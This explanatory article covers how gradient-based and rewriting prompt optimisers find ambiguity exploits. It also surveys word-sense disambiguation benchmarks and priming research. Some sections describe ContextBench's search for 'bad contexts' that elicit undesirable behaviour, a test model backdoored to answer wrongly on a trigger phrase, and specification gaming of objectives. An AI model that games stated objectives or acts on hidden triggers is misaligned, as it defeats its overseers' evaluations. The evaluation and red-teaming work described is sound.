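# How prompt optimisers exploit words with more than one meaning

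## Prompt optimisers and the scores they maximise

A prompt optimiser is a program that repeatedly edits the text a language model reads and keeps the edits that raise a score. In one test from *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025), the text was a short story about a politician's healthcare plan. The goal was to make the model more likely to call the plan "rash", meaning hasty. The optimiser produced a sentence about shingles, fever and headache, which favours "rash" in its other sense, a skin condition.

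The score in that test was a text-level objective, a number computed from a text or from a model's response to it. The designers intended one meaning of "rash", but the score depended only on the word's form. An ambiguity exploit is an edit that raises a score through a sense or association other than the intended one. How a program finds such an edit depends on what the score measures and how the program searches.

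### Tokens, logits and the logit difference

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After each token, it outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The network first computes a raw score, called a logit, for each word: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". A function called softmax then raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

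The logit difference is one word's logit minus another's. Since softmax divides every word by the same total, the total cancels when one compares two words, and what remains is

```
log( p(a) / p(b) ) = logit(a) − logit(b)
```

In the toy example the difference between "all" and "the" is 0.3, so "all" is e^0.3, or about 1.35, times as probable as "the".

In the story task in *ContextBench*, each story leads up to a word that follows naturally, and the optimiser may change one sentence in the middle to make a second word, chosen by the designers, more likely. The score is the logit of the second word minus the logit of the first. One story, about a hiker called Max, ends with "When Max reached the summit, he was", where the natural word is "triumphant" and the chosen word is "injured". The optimiser had Max check the weather carefully and then choose unsuitable gear, which is the sort of edit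 the designers were hoping for.

In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a guide to experiments on model internals, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) trust the logit difference between two words more than the other common measures. It ignores anything that raises both words' logits equally, such as a change that makes any adjective more likely at that point. It also changes more steadily than probability does. Adding 2 to a word's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. This matters a good deal for an optimiser, because the logit difference can show progress even when the target word starts with almost no probability.

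In the same guide, Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a logit difference can grow because the target word's logit rose or because the other word's logit fell. Suppose an edit to the toy example lowers the logit of "all" from 1.2 to 0.2 and that of "the" from 0.9 to −1.1, and leaves the other two words' logits unchanged. The difference rises from 0.3 to 1.3, but the probability of "all" falls from 0.44 to about 0.37. They therefore advise looking at the two words separately as well.

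### Cross-entropy as a stand-in for fluency

Optimisers meant to produce readable text need a measure of readability, usually cross-entropy. At each token in a text, cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. In the toy example, it is 0.82 if the next word is "all" and 2.53 if it is "that". The mean cross-entropy is the average over the whole text, and a lower value means the text is more predictable. Some papers report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of that average.

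In *Fluent dreaming for language models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) used the model Pythia-12B to measure the cross-entropy of twelve-token passages from the Pile, a large collection of training text. The mean was 3.7 and the standard deviation 1.1, and they treat anything below about 6 as within the range of ordinary text. Graham and colleagues point out that a word repeated over and over gets an excellent cross-entropy because it is easy to predict, so very low values are suspicious too. Cross-entropy measures only predictability, so a fluent sentence about skin disease can score as well as one about public spending.

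### Features inside the model

An optimiser can also target a model's internal activity. For each token, this activity is a vector, or long list of numbers, and interpretability researchers usually assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors. Models seem to represent many more concepts than their vectors have dimensions, so the directions overlap, and a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

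A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to pull the overlapping directions apart. In the standard form, which *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) sets out, it consists of two steps:

```
z = σ( W_enc · h + b_enc )
ĥ = W_dec · z + b_dec
```

Here h is the model's vector and z is a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero for any given token. Training adjusts the matrices W and offsets b, σ is a simple non-linear function, and ĥ is an attempt to rebuild h from the few non-zero entries of z. Each position in z is a feature. Its value is the feature's activation, and the matching column of W_dec is the feature's direction in the model. Ideally, a feature stands for one concept. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic. The best known of these features responds to the Golden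 Gate Bridge and, according to Anthropic, does so in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust the labels. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the time the bridge feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge, because the label is based only on the strongest examples. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) found that an autoencoder may spread one concept over many partly redundant features. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists duplicated features and features that absorb one another among the method's known failures. An optimiser that maximises "the feature for X" is therefore maximising a number that somebody has interpreted as X, and that number is an imperfect measure of X even before the optimiser makes its first edit.

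### How a gradient-based optimiser edits text

An optimiser working on an image can make a pixel slightly brighter and check whether the score improves. Text doesn't allow such small changes, because each position holds one whole token. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the model's gradient to estimate which token swaps are likely to improve the score, then tests them. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) describes the procedure roughly as follows.

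1. Write the prompt as a table with a row for each position and a column for each token in the vocabulary. Put a 1 where the actual token stands and a 0 everywhere else.
2. Run the model, compute the score, and work backwards through the network to obtain the gradient. This gives every cell of the table an estimate of how the score would change if the token in that column stood in that row.
3. Draw up a shortlist of the tokens with the best estimates.
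4. Make a batch of candidate prompts, each differing from the current one by a single token from the shortlist.
5. Run the model on every candidate, keep the one with the best real score, and start again.

The procedure uses the gradient only to propose candidates and makes the final decision based on the measured score. It does not use dictionary definitions, the topic of the text or the designer's reason for choosing the target.

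The estimates used to propose swaps are also rather unreliable. Cardoso and colleagues tested the procedure on features of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and found that swaps with mediocre estimates improved the score nearly as often as swaps with excellent ones, although the largest improvements clustered near the top of the ranking. Runs that started from the same prompt reached different final activations, with a median spread of a fifth of the strongest activation found in ordinary text. A single strange solution therefore shows that an optimiser can reach the score that way, but is little evidence of how often it will.

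GCG has no reason to prefer readable text, and its output is usually a jumble of word fragments, punctuation and several languages. Thompson and colleagues added a penalty for this and called the result Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO). It searches for the prompt t with the highest value of

```
L_λ(t) = f(t) − (λ/n) · Σ H( m(t_≤i), t_i+1 )      summed over i = 0, …, n − 1
```

The first term, f(t), is the quantity the optimiser tries to raise, such as a logit difference or the activation of a feature. The prompt has n tokens; t_≤i is the tokens up to the i-th, and t_i+1 is the one after it. The model's predictions for the next token are m(t_≤i), and H is the cross-entropy between those predictions and the actual next token, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. Dividing the sum by n gives the prompt's mean cross-entropy. The weight λ (lambda), which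 is zero or larger, sets how much of f(t) the optimiser should give up to make the text more predictable.

Papers either maximise f minus the penalty, as above, or minimise −f plus the penalty, and Cardoso and colleagues use both forms correctly. *ContextBench* prints −f plus λ/n times the sum of the log-probabilities. Because log-probabilities are negative, minimising that expression would favour unpredictable text, and maximising it would push f down. The printed sign is presumably a slip, since the paper explains that a higher λ gives more fluent output, which fits the formula of Thompson and colleagues.

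No single λ suits every target, so EPO uses several at once. It keeps a population of M prompts and uses the GCG method to make r edited copies of each. For each of M different values of λ, it picks the copy with the best L_λ. Thompson and colleagues used eight values between 0.1 and 10, with 32 copies per prompt and 300 rounds, which took about 200 seconds on one graphics processor. Every 30 rounds they discarded all but one prompt, because the search tends to get stuck where no single swap helps. GCG is equivalent to EPO with one prompt and λ equal to zero.

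One experiment with EPO shows what the weight does. The target next word was "dog", and f was the logit of "dog" minus the highest logit of any other word, so f is positive when "dog" is the model's first choice. The table gives L_λ at three weights for three of the prompts EPO found, calculated from the published logit differences and perplexities.

| Prompt | f(t) | Mean cross-entropy | L at λ = 0.1 | L at λ = 1 | L at λ = 10 |
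|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your" | 0.97 | 4.51 | 0.52 | −3.54 | **−44.15** |
| "canine not running is shown by 1. >The" | 3.24 | 5.34 | 2.71 | **−2.10** | −50.12 |
| "canine not running", then code symbols and loose words | 4.57 | 8.81 | **3.69** | −4.24 | −83.55 |

At each weight, a different prompt has the highest score, shown in bold. The three prompts form a Pareto frontier, along which a higher f comes only with less predictable text. Even the most fluent of the three is hardly good English.

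It is less clear whether the penalty makes the results easier to understand. Cardoso and colleagues had three people rate optimised prompts for 60 features, and GCG with a fluency weight of 1 did no better than GCG without the penalty. Their targets, however, were features rather than next words. Their own method, which introduces the penalty gradually, got higher ratings, but it also differs from GCG in other ways.

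### Optimisers that rewrite in whole sentences

Another family of methods uses a language model to edit the prompt. PRewrite (Kong et al., 2024) trains this model by reinforcement learning, while simpler set-ups describe the task to a capable model and ask for candidates. These methods are "black-box" because they need no access to the internals of the model under test, whereas GCG and EPO are "white-box". The black-box methods write fluent text and can change a whole sentence at once, but they cannot follow a gradient, and in *ContextBench* they were weaker at activating a chosen feature.

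For the story task, Graham and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full story, the wanted word and the unwanted word, and asked it to keep the style and avoid plot elements that clash with the surrounding text. These instructions convey part of the intended meaning that the logit difference leaves out, so a rewriter that follows them has some reason to write about healthcare policy rather than dermatology. EPO lacks this guidance because it is given only the logit difference.

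Hybrid methods combine gradient search with rewriting by a language model. In EPO-Assist, one of the two variants that Graham and colleagues built, GPT-4o receives EPO's current candidates every 50 rounds and proposes more natural versions, which EPO then continues to edit. GPT-4o is not given the target word, so it has to work from the candidates alone. If the search has already drifted towards a second meaning of the word, GPT-4o may well write more natural prompts for that meaning.

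### What evaluators want from these tools

Developers want to know before release which inputs make a model behave badly, but they can't try every input. Graham and colleagues describe the task as finding "bad contexts", changes to the text of a prompt that bring out undesirable behaviour. Given a context in which a model behaves well, the task is to find a related one in which the same model does not. Checking a proposed context is often simple, since one can run the model and read the output. Finding one is hard, so an automatic optimiser is an obvious tool to try.

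To test such tools, *ContextBench* includes models with a known hidden fault. One is a small model trained to answer science questions wrongly whenever a certain phrase appears in the prompt. The optimiser's score rises as wrong answers become more probable, and the evaluator hopes the optimised text will contain the phrase or at least point to it. Graham and colleagues want the text to be fluent because fluent text is more likely to appear in real use and should reveal more about what triggers the behaviour.

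One objection to prompt optimisation is that enough search over tokens can probably get almost any model to output almost anything, so the existence of a context that produces a bad output is weak evidence about the model. A reply is that some contexts are much closer than others to what the model will meet in practice, and that those are the ones to look for. But then a high score isn't enough, and it also matters what text the optimiser found and why it works.

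Specification gaming means satisfying the letter of a stated objective while missing its purpose. Thompson and colleagues encountered it in the "dog" experiment, which aimed to find contexts that lead up to the word. The simplest way to make a model predict "dog" is to write "dog" several times, and the optimiser often did this. When the researchers rejected any prompt that contained the letters "dog", in upper or lower case, EPO used "canine" instead.

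Graham and colleagues count the use of alternative word meanings as specification gaming, along with inserting the target word and using a conjunction to reverse what a sentence implies. The remedy from the "dog" experiment does not work for alternative meanings. A filter on letters can catch a repeated "rash" but not "shingles", and a list of banned words would have to include every word associated with any of the target's meanings.

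## Homonymy, polysemy and telling word senses apart

Banning every word associated with any meaning of "rash" would first require a list of its meanings, and it isn't obvious how many meanings a word has. The shingles sentence clearly uses "rash" in a different sense from the one the designers had in mind. Other cases are harder to judge, and the answer depends largely on whether the meanings are related.

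### Kinds of ambiguity

In homonymy, unrelated meanings happen to share one form. *Polysemy and Philosophy* (Liu, 2025) gives the standard example of a river bank and a financial bank. A polysemous word has several related senses, and linguists distinguish regular from irregular polysemy.

Regular polysemy follows a pattern that many words share. "Lamb" and "chicken" each name an animal and its meat, "glass" names a material and a thing made of it, and "newspaper" and "magazine" each name a printed copy and the company that publishes it. Usually the name of one thing has spread to something associated with it.

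Irregular polysemy mostly comes from metaphor. For example, "expire" can mean that a person dies or that a bank card stops being valid. A metaphor can be based on almost any resemblance, so one can't predict these senses from how other words behave, and many of them exist in only one language.

An idiom is a phrase whose meaning one can't work out from its words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) mentions "kick the bucket", which arguably can mean either to die or to literally kick a bucket. Similarly, "cold feet" can mean a loss of nerve or feet that are physically cold.

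Vagueness is different from ambiguity. "Bald" has one meaning, but no sharp line separates bald people from the rest. Kennedy, in *Ambiguity and vagueness*, describes vagueness as uncertainty about what a term means, and ambiguity as uncertainty about which meaning goes with the form. A word can also be general without being ambiguous. "Aunt" covers a mother's sister and a father's sister with a single meaning. If a designer pictured a mother's sister and the optimiser wrote about a father's, the text might surprise the designer, but "aunt" would still have its intended sense.

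### Three tests on four expressions

Word history is one way to tell homonyms from polysemous words, since homonyms should have separate origins. Dictionaries are another, because they usually give homonyms separate entries and number the senses of a polysemous word under a single entry. In the zeugma test, a word is used once with two meanings to see whether the result sounds odd. Colours can be light and so can feathers, but "The colours and the feathers are light" sounds wrong, which is evidence that "light" has two meanings.

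| Expression | Word history | Dictionary entries | Zeugma test | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bank" | Two routes into English, probably from one distant root | Separate | "The bank was muddy and refused my loan" is odd | Homonymy |
| "newspaper" | One word, extended from the paper to its publisher | One, with several senses | "The newspaper on the table fired its editor" is odd | Regular polysemy |
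| "cold feet" | Two ordinary words; the figurative meaning belongs to the phrase | The phrase has its own | "The bridegroom and the skater got cold feet" works only as a joke | Idiom against literal reading |
| "rash" | Two separate sources | Separate | Not possible, because one word is an adjective and the other a noun | Homonymy |

"Bank" is a textbook homonym, though etymologists usually trace both its meanings to the same old Germanic root. The financial word came through Italian, from a money-changer's bench, and the riverside word is probably Scandinavian. Speakers today see no connection between them, and Liu points out that etymology and intuition can conflict in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a test that supports the speakers' intuition: "That bank isn't a bank" is awkward but can make sense, whereas "She is an aunt but she isn't an aunt" is a contradiction.

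"Rash" is a clearer case of homonymy. Merriam-Webster's entry *rash* describes the adjective and the noun as homonyms with distinct sources. The adjective comes from a Middle English word meaning "active, quick, eager". The noun first appears in 1696 and probably goes back, through French, to the Latin for "scrape". Dictionary.com's entry *rash* gives slightly different dates but the same two sources. The noun is also polysemous, since "a rash of complaints" is a metaphor based on the skin condition.

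So "rash" in the healthcare story is strictly a case of homonymy. It can easily be mistaken for polysemy, because researchers who work on disambiguation often call any word with more than one listed sense polysemous. Programs also confuse the noun "rash" with the adjective. Merriam-Webster compiles its recent examples automatically, and in June 2026 those for the adjective included a sentence about the blistering rash of shingles, the same illness the optimiser had used.

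The result of the zeugma test for a polysemous word depends on which senses the sentence combines. Liu marks "The magazine on the table just held a press conference" as odd. Yet it sounds normal to say that a book is interesting and weighs two kilos, although the first describes its content and the second the physical object. Even the same pair of senses can give different results. It sounds normal to say that a school caught fire while celebrating its students' graduation, but seems odd to say that it caught fire while visiting the museum. A normal-sounding sentence therefore doesn't prove that a word has one meaning, and an odd sentence may be odd for some unrelated reason. *Ambiguity Tests, Polysemy, and Copredication* finds that the objection such sentences raise to the tests fails on several theories of how the sentences work, but concedes that the tests may be much harder to carry out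 than people had thought.

Translation is another possible check for ambiguity, but a word can have more than one translation without being ambiguous. Other languages would be expected to have separate words for a river bank and a financial bank. But Mandarin also has separate words for a father's mother and a mother's mother, and nobody concludes from this that "grandmother" is ambiguous in English.

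Psychologists distinguish homonymy from polysemy by how people process the meanings. The meanings of a homonym tend to inhibit one another, while closely related senses often make each other easier to recognise. Distantly related senses, as in many metaphors, behave more like homonyms, so this criterion gives a different border from a dictionary's.

### Choosing a sense from a list

Word-sense disambiguation turns the question into a task for a program. The program receives a word, its context and a list of possible senses, called a sense inventory, and has to choose the sense that fits. Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026), in *WiC is Not WSD*, write this as

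```
s* = argmax P( s | w, c )      over all senses s in S(w)
```

Here w is the word, c is its context and S(w) is the word's inventory of senses. The chosen sense s* is the one in S(w) with the highest probability given w and c.

Most English research uses WordNet, a large database of words and senses. WordNet 3.0, as Wordnik reproduces it, gives four senses of "rash". The noun can mean a red eruption of the skin or a series of unpleasant occurrences. The adjective can mean "marked by defiant disregard for danger or consequences" or "imprudently incurring risk". It is hard to say which adjective sense fits a hasty healthcare plan.

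Researchers score a program by the share of its choices that match labels assigned by human annotators. The most-frequent-sense baseline, which ignores context and always chooses a word's most common sense, scores 61.6% on the newest English test set. For years the best systems trained for the task scored between 79% and 83% on the standard collection of tests, and researchers took this for a limit on the designs.

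In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) traced much of the problem to the labels. They began with 4,917 test items that other researchers had already corrected, and used a panel of models to flag 363 labels that looked wrong. Three professional lexicographers then reviewed those items independently. If at least two chose the same sense, it became the label, and otherwise the item was dropped. The review changed 211 labels and removed 56 items.

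The same GPT-5.5 answers scored 85.4% against the original labels, 91.8% after the earlier correction and 95.6% after the new one, the best result among the 57 models tested. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored within a point of it, and the differences were not statistically reliable.

The corrections may be biased, because the review could change a label only where models disputed it, and so always towards a reading that some model chose. Claude Fable 5 came out after the flagging and still gained 3.3 points from the last correction, compared with 3.8 for GPT-5.5. The new labels therefore probably don't just reflect GPT-5.5's biases, although models trained on similar data could make the same mistakes.

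The training data had the same problem. Philippov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 relabel SemCor, the corpus most of the older systems learned from, and it disagreed with about 21% of the existing labels. They then retrained three older systems on the new labels and changed nothing else. On the original test labels, which people had assigned long before, the systems gained 2.4 to 3.4 points. The improvement came entirely from items whose correct sense was not the first one in WordNet, so the old training labels had apparently used the first sense too often.

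The 95.6% score is an upper bound on what the model could do unaided, because the model gets the list of senses and only has to choose one. The list also puts common senses first, which might help a model that favours the top of the list. To check this, Philippov and colleagues shuffled the lists for five models. Always choosing the first option would then have scored 25.2%, but the models' scores fell by only 0.23 points on average.

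More important for the healthcare story, each list contains senses of a single part of speech. The adjective "rash" and the noun "rash" never appear in the same list, so the benchmark doesn't test the confusion that the optimiser exploited. Its sentences also come from ordinary texts, and a sentence that an optimiser has steered towards the wrong reading may well be harder to interpret correctly.

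Sometimes a sense inventory doesn't include the meaning a word has in a sentence. WordNet's only sense for "mute" was being unable to speak, which didn't fit a sentence wishing that political leaders were "mute", and none of its senses of "even" fitted "even as". Idioms such as "cold feet" cause the same problem whenever a program looks up one word at a time.

### How far experts agree

On the 363 flagged items, all three lexicographers chose the same sense only 35.5% of the time. To allow for lucky matches, researchers usually report kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

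```
κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)
```

P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement one would expect by chance. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they do no better than chance. In Fleiss's version, which works for more than two raters, P_o is the average share of pairs of raters who agree. Here that share was about 54.4% and chance agreement about 1.5%, so

```
κ = (0.544 − 0.015) / (1 − 0.015) = 0.537
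```

Researchers conventionally call a kappa between about 0.4 and 0.6 moderate. Chance agreement is so low here because the calculation pools the senses of all the words. When Philippov and colleagues instead calculated chance agreement from each word's own short list of senses, kappa fell to 0.43.

These were the items on which strong models disputed the label, so the figures describe difficult cases rather than ordinary words. Many of the lexicographers' disagreements were also slight. In a report about a jury, two lexicographers gave "evidence" its everyday sense and the third gave it its legal one. In another item, they differed over whether "says" meant speaking aloud or stating an opinion.

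WordNet draws more of these distinctions than most dictionaries. For a sample of 100 words, it has 4.44 senses per word, while five professional dictionaries average 3.24. Philippov and colleagues therefore merged the closest senses, using a map their company had made for language learners. Rescoring the same lexicographers' answers with the merged senses gave a kappa of 0.740, or 0.60 with chance agreement calculated separately for each word. GPT-5.5's accuracy on the 307 hard items kept after the review rose from 66.1% to 87.0%.

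Some of that rise is automatic, because merging senses can turn a wrong answer into a right one but never the reverse. As a control, Philippov and colleagues merged senses at random into groups of the same sizes. The top three models gained 9 to 10 points from random merging and 19 to 22 from the real map. Three public inventories also produced large gains, though smaller than those from the company's own map.

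With the merged senses, a model and a lexicographer agreed about as well as two lexicographers did, with an average kappa of 0.81 for both pairings. Between two models it was 0.93. Philippov and colleagues read the higher agreement between models as a sign of shared biases, so a second model's agreement is rather weak evidence that the first has found the right sense.

### Comparing and discovering senses without a list

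The Word-in-Context task, or WiC, doesn't need a list of senses. A program reads two sentences that contain the same word and answers whether the word means the same in both. Zhou and colleagues found this harder for models than disambiguation, even though it has only two possible answers. They tested six open models from the Llama 3, Mistral and DeepSeek families on 20 words with clearly different senses, such as "crane" and "spring". When the models saw the list of senses and could reason before answering, they chose the right sense for a single sentence 92.7% of the time but judged only 84.9% of the pairs correctly. Without the list, they judged 78.5% of the pairs correctly.

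Part of the gap arises because a model has to be right about both sentences. If it is right about each one 92.7% of the time and its errors are independent, it will be right about both only 86% of the time. The models also tended to see different senses where there was only one. In the better set-up, they recognised 95.4% of the pairs with different senses but only 73.8% of the pairs with the same sense. In one example, people took "club" to mean an organised group in both sentences, while the model separated a social club from a decision-making body.

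Zhou and colleagues also built a set of pairs from WordNet's finer senses and asked people to review 140 of the model's answers that did not match the labels. The reviewers agreed with the model in 76 cases and found that it had misunderstood the word in one of the sentences in only 19. Most of the apparent errors therefore came from disputes about where one sense ends and the next begins, or from doubtful labels.

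Word-sense induction requires even more of the program, which has to sort many uses of a word into groups by sense without a list of senses. *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved* (Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch, 2025) tested this on a sample of SemCor that kept the natural mix of common and rare senses. The paper scored the groups with B-cubed. For each use of a word, B-cubed measures how many of the other uses in its group share its sense, and how many of the uses with that sense are in the group. The score combines the two.

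The simplest method, putting every use of a word in a single group, scored 74.4. The best method that didn't use a dictionary scored 74.0, while one that used Wiktionary's examples and its number of senses scored 76.0. Asking a language model to sort the uses worked less well. On the development data, GPT-4o scored 66.9, compared with 73.6 for the single group. GPT-4o and the two Llama models in the study date from 2024, so newer models might do better.

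Putting every use of a word into a single group does well because many words in ordinary text have only one sense, and when a word has several, one usually dominates. But a single group doesn't help an evaluator find a target word's second meanings, because it doesn't separate them from the main one. A dictionary still seems a better place to start for that.

### Graded judgements

*AmbiStory* (Gehring and Roth, 2025) asks people how plausible each reading of an ambiguous word is, whereas disambiguation benchmarks usually assume that each use of a word has one right sense. The dataset has 633 short story openings, each with three sentences of background and a fourth that allows two readings of one word. In one opening, a couple who grow exotic fruit are running out of it, "so they went out for a date". Crowdworkers wrote two endings for each opening, one favouring each reading, and a third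 version has no ending. At least five people rated each reading in each version from 1 (inconceivable) to 5 (certain), giving 19,049 ratings.

Adding an ending changed the average rating of a reading by about 0.8 points. Raters chose 1 or 5 about half the time and 3 least often, so most people preferred one reading. They still disagreed a good deal about how ambiguous a story was (Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does, was 0.506). Rare senses also got low ratings when the context didn't support them. When a story called hotel blankets "lousy", every rater gave "very bad" a 5, but "infested with lice" got only 2s and 3s.

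Gehring and Roth counted a model's rating as accurate if it fell within one standard deviation of the human average, or within one point if the standard deviation was less than one point. DeepSeek-V3, the best model they tested, was accurate on 81.6% of items, compared with 89.2% for individual human raters.

These stories resemble the story task in *ContextBench*. Graham and colleagues require that the target word can plausibly follow the edited text, but the logit difference doesn't show which sense the word has there. Human ratings could show which sense is intended, at least when the two senses are distinct enough.

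A word's senses are not always far enough apart for evaluators to agree that its meaning has changed. Gehring and Roth use "homonym" loosely, and a few of their words have related senses. For "drooling", most raters gave a 5 both to letting saliva run and to being envious. If an optimiser changes "rash" from meaning hasty to meaning an itchy skin condition, an evaluator can call the new sense wrong and expect no argument. When "newspaper" changes from meaning the copy to meaning the company, the change is easy to see, but whether it matters depends on what the designer wanted to measure. If the optimiser only moves between WordNet's two adjective senses of "rash", even lexicographers might not agree that the meaning has changed.

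## Priming in people and in language models

Psychologists use "priming" to mean that an earlier word makes a related word easier for people to recognise. In a language model, the earlier word makes the related word more probable, so words about skin disease can make "rash" more likely even when nothing else in the text calls for it. Psychologists have studied priming for over fifty years, and much of their research uses ambiguous words, so it gives some idea of what happens to a meaning that doesn't fit the context.

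### Faster recognition of related words

In *Facilitation in Recognizing Pairs of Words*, Meyer and Schvaneveldt (1971) showed 12 high-school students two strings of letters at a time, one above the other. The students pressed a "yes" key if both strings were words and a "no" key otherwise. Some pairs were words that people commonly associate, such as "bread" and "butter" or "nurse" and "doctor". Others recombined the same words into unassociated pairs, such as "bread" and "doctor". On average, the students took 855 milliseconds to accept an associated pair and 940 to accept an unassociated one. Eleven of the twelve were faster on associated pairs by more than 30 milliseconds.

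In a second experiment, another 12 students judged whether the two strings were the same kind, meaning both words or both non-words. They responded 117 milliseconds faster when the two words were associated than when they were not, and their error rate was 2.4% rather than 8.7%.

Both tasks required the students only to recognise words, not to think about their meaning. Meyer and Schvaneveldt suggested that memory stores associated words close together, so that finding one makes the other quicker to find. They chose the pairs from records of free association, in which people say the first word that another word brings to mind. Such words needn't be similar in meaning. Bread and butter, for example, are quite different things that people often eat and mention together.

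A dozen students is a tiny sample, but the effect has held up well. *Measuring the Semantic Priming Effect Across Many Languages* (Buchanan, Cuccolo and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 25,163 participants in 19 languages. A journal had accepted the plan before the team collected any data, so the researchers couldn't adjust their predictions to the results. Participants saw a long series of letter strings and decided whether each was a word. They recognised a word about 31 milliseconds faster after a related word than after an unrelated one, or 27 to 28 milliseconds faster with extreme response times excluded. Priming appeared in all 19 languages, and English had one of the smallest effects.

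The saving is smaller than in 1971, probably because Meyer and Schvaneveldt used only strong associates and showed both words at once. The average is much more dependable than the result for any one person or word. When Buchanan and colleagues split each participant's trials in half, the priming in the two halves was almost unrelated (a reliability of 0.08, where 1 is perfect). Reliability for individual words was 0.56, and they estimated that reaching 0.80 would take roughly 557 participants per word. A few closely related pairs, such as "rescue" and "save", showed a strong effect in the opposite direction. A small experiment is therefore weak evidence of how well any particular pair primes.

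Priming's bad reputation comes from research on social priming, the idea that words can change how people behave. In 1996, Bargh, Chen and Burrows reported that students walked more slowly down a corridor after unscrambling sentences that contained words about old age. Doyen and colleagues failed to reproduce this in 2012 when they timed the walk with sensors, and many similar findings have also failed to replicate. These failures don't count against the finding that people recognise a word faster after seeing a related one, which is a much more modest claim supported by far more data.

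### Ambiguous words in sentences

In 1979 David Swinney used priming to find out which meanings of an ambiguous word people retrieve. Participants listened to a passage about a man who found spiders, roaches and other "bugs" in his room. While they listened, a string of letters appeared on a screen, and they had to decide whether it was a word. When the string appeared immediately after "bugs", they recognised both "ant" and "spy" faster than the unrelated word "sew", although the passage was about insects. When it appeared three syllables later, they recognised only "ant" faster. People seemed to retrieve both meanings for a moment and then drop the one that didn't fit.

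Onifer and Swinney (1981), in *Accessing lexical ambiguities during sentence comprehension*, tested whether people retrieve a word's second meaning even when it is rare. They used words with one meaning that accounted for at least 75% of uses and another that accounted for less than 25%. According to a summary in *Cross modal lexical decision*, both meanings were primed immediately after the word, whichever one the sentence favoured, and after 1.5 seconds only the fitting one was. If people tried the common meaning first and stopped as soon as it fitted, the rare one should not have been primed in sentences that favoured the common one. In some other experiments, people had settled on one meaning within 200 milliseconds.

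Rare meanings take readers more effort even when the context points to them. In 1988, Duffy, Morris and Rayner tracked readers' eye movements, using some words with two about equally common meanings and others with one dominant meaning, such as "port", which more often means a harbour than a wine. When the start of a sentence pointed to the rarer meaning of a word like "port", readers looked at it for longer than at an unambiguous control word. This delay is now called the subordinate bias effect. Words with two about equally common meanings caused no such delay if the context had already settled which one applied.

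Rarity explains part of the delay, since readers also slow down at an unambiguous word that is about as rare as the wine sense of "port". But they look back more often at the ambiguous word, which suggests that the dominant meaning also interferes.

Early experiments had found that people recognise ambiguous words faster than unambiguous ones. In 2002 Rodd, Gaskell and Marslen-Wilson showed that these experiments had not separated two opposite effects. People were slower to recognise words with unrelated meanings, such as "bark", and faster to recognise words with many related senses, such as "twist".

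Most priming fades within seconds, but a single sentence can apparently shift which meaning of a word a person prefers for longer than that. In experiments that Rodd and colleagues published in 2013, people heard sentences that used ambiguous words in their rarer meanings. About 20 minutes later, the researchers presented the words alone and asked for an associated word. People gave answers related to the rarer meaning more often than they did for words they hadn't heard earlier. Later web experiments with 78 and 181 participants found the same effect when people read the sentence and then heard the word, or the reverse.

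### Primes that help and primes that distract

In *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming*, Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2020) tested BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, on word pairs that show priming in people. BERT fills in a blank using the text on both sides of it, whereas the models discussed so far predict the next token from the text before it. Each test placed one word before a sentence with a blank. For the target "pilot", the sentence was "I want to become a ___", the related prime was "airplane" and the unrelated prime was "table".

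Misra and colleagues measured the result in surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of a word's probability. With T for the target word, they defined facilitation, F, as

```
F = surprisal(T after the unrelated prime) − surprisal(T after the related prime)
  = log2( P(T after the related prime) / P(T after the unrelated prime) )
```

F is positive when the related prime makes the target more probable, and each extra unit means another doubling of the target's probability. Unlike the logit difference, which compares two words after the same prompt, F compares one word across two prompts.

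The main question was whether the rest of the sentence changes the effect. Many words fit "He lost the ___ yesterday", but few fit "She opened the door using a ___". The researchers measured how tightly a sentence constrains its blank by the probability BERT gives its top word, averaged over two sizes of the model. They tested 2,112 sets of a target word and its primes, each in ten sentences ranging from loose to tight and in a neutral sentence that gave no clue to the missing word.

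The related prime helped most in the neutral sentence, and the benefit shrank as the constraint rose. In highly constraining sentences, the related prime often made the target word less likely. One such sentence described a young artist who spent many hours a day on something. With "champagne" in front, the larger BERT gave "painting" a probability of 0.79 and "drawing" 0.06. With "drawing" in front, "painting" fell to 0.10 and "drawing" rose to 0.88. Facilitation was log2(0.10 / 0.79), or about −3, so the related prime made "painting" roughly eight times less likely.

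In that example the prime took the target's place, but a prime can also distract without doing so. In a sentence about cooking eggs, ___ and toast, "bacon" had a probability of 0.78 after the prime "meteorite". After "pork", it dropped out of the top five words, behind "tea" and "cheese", and "pork" didn't replace it. Misra and colleagues also applied a stricter test, in which the target had to be more likely after the related prime than after the unrelated prime or with no prime. By that test, the smaller BERT showed priming in fewer than half of the cases once the constraint passed about 0.7.

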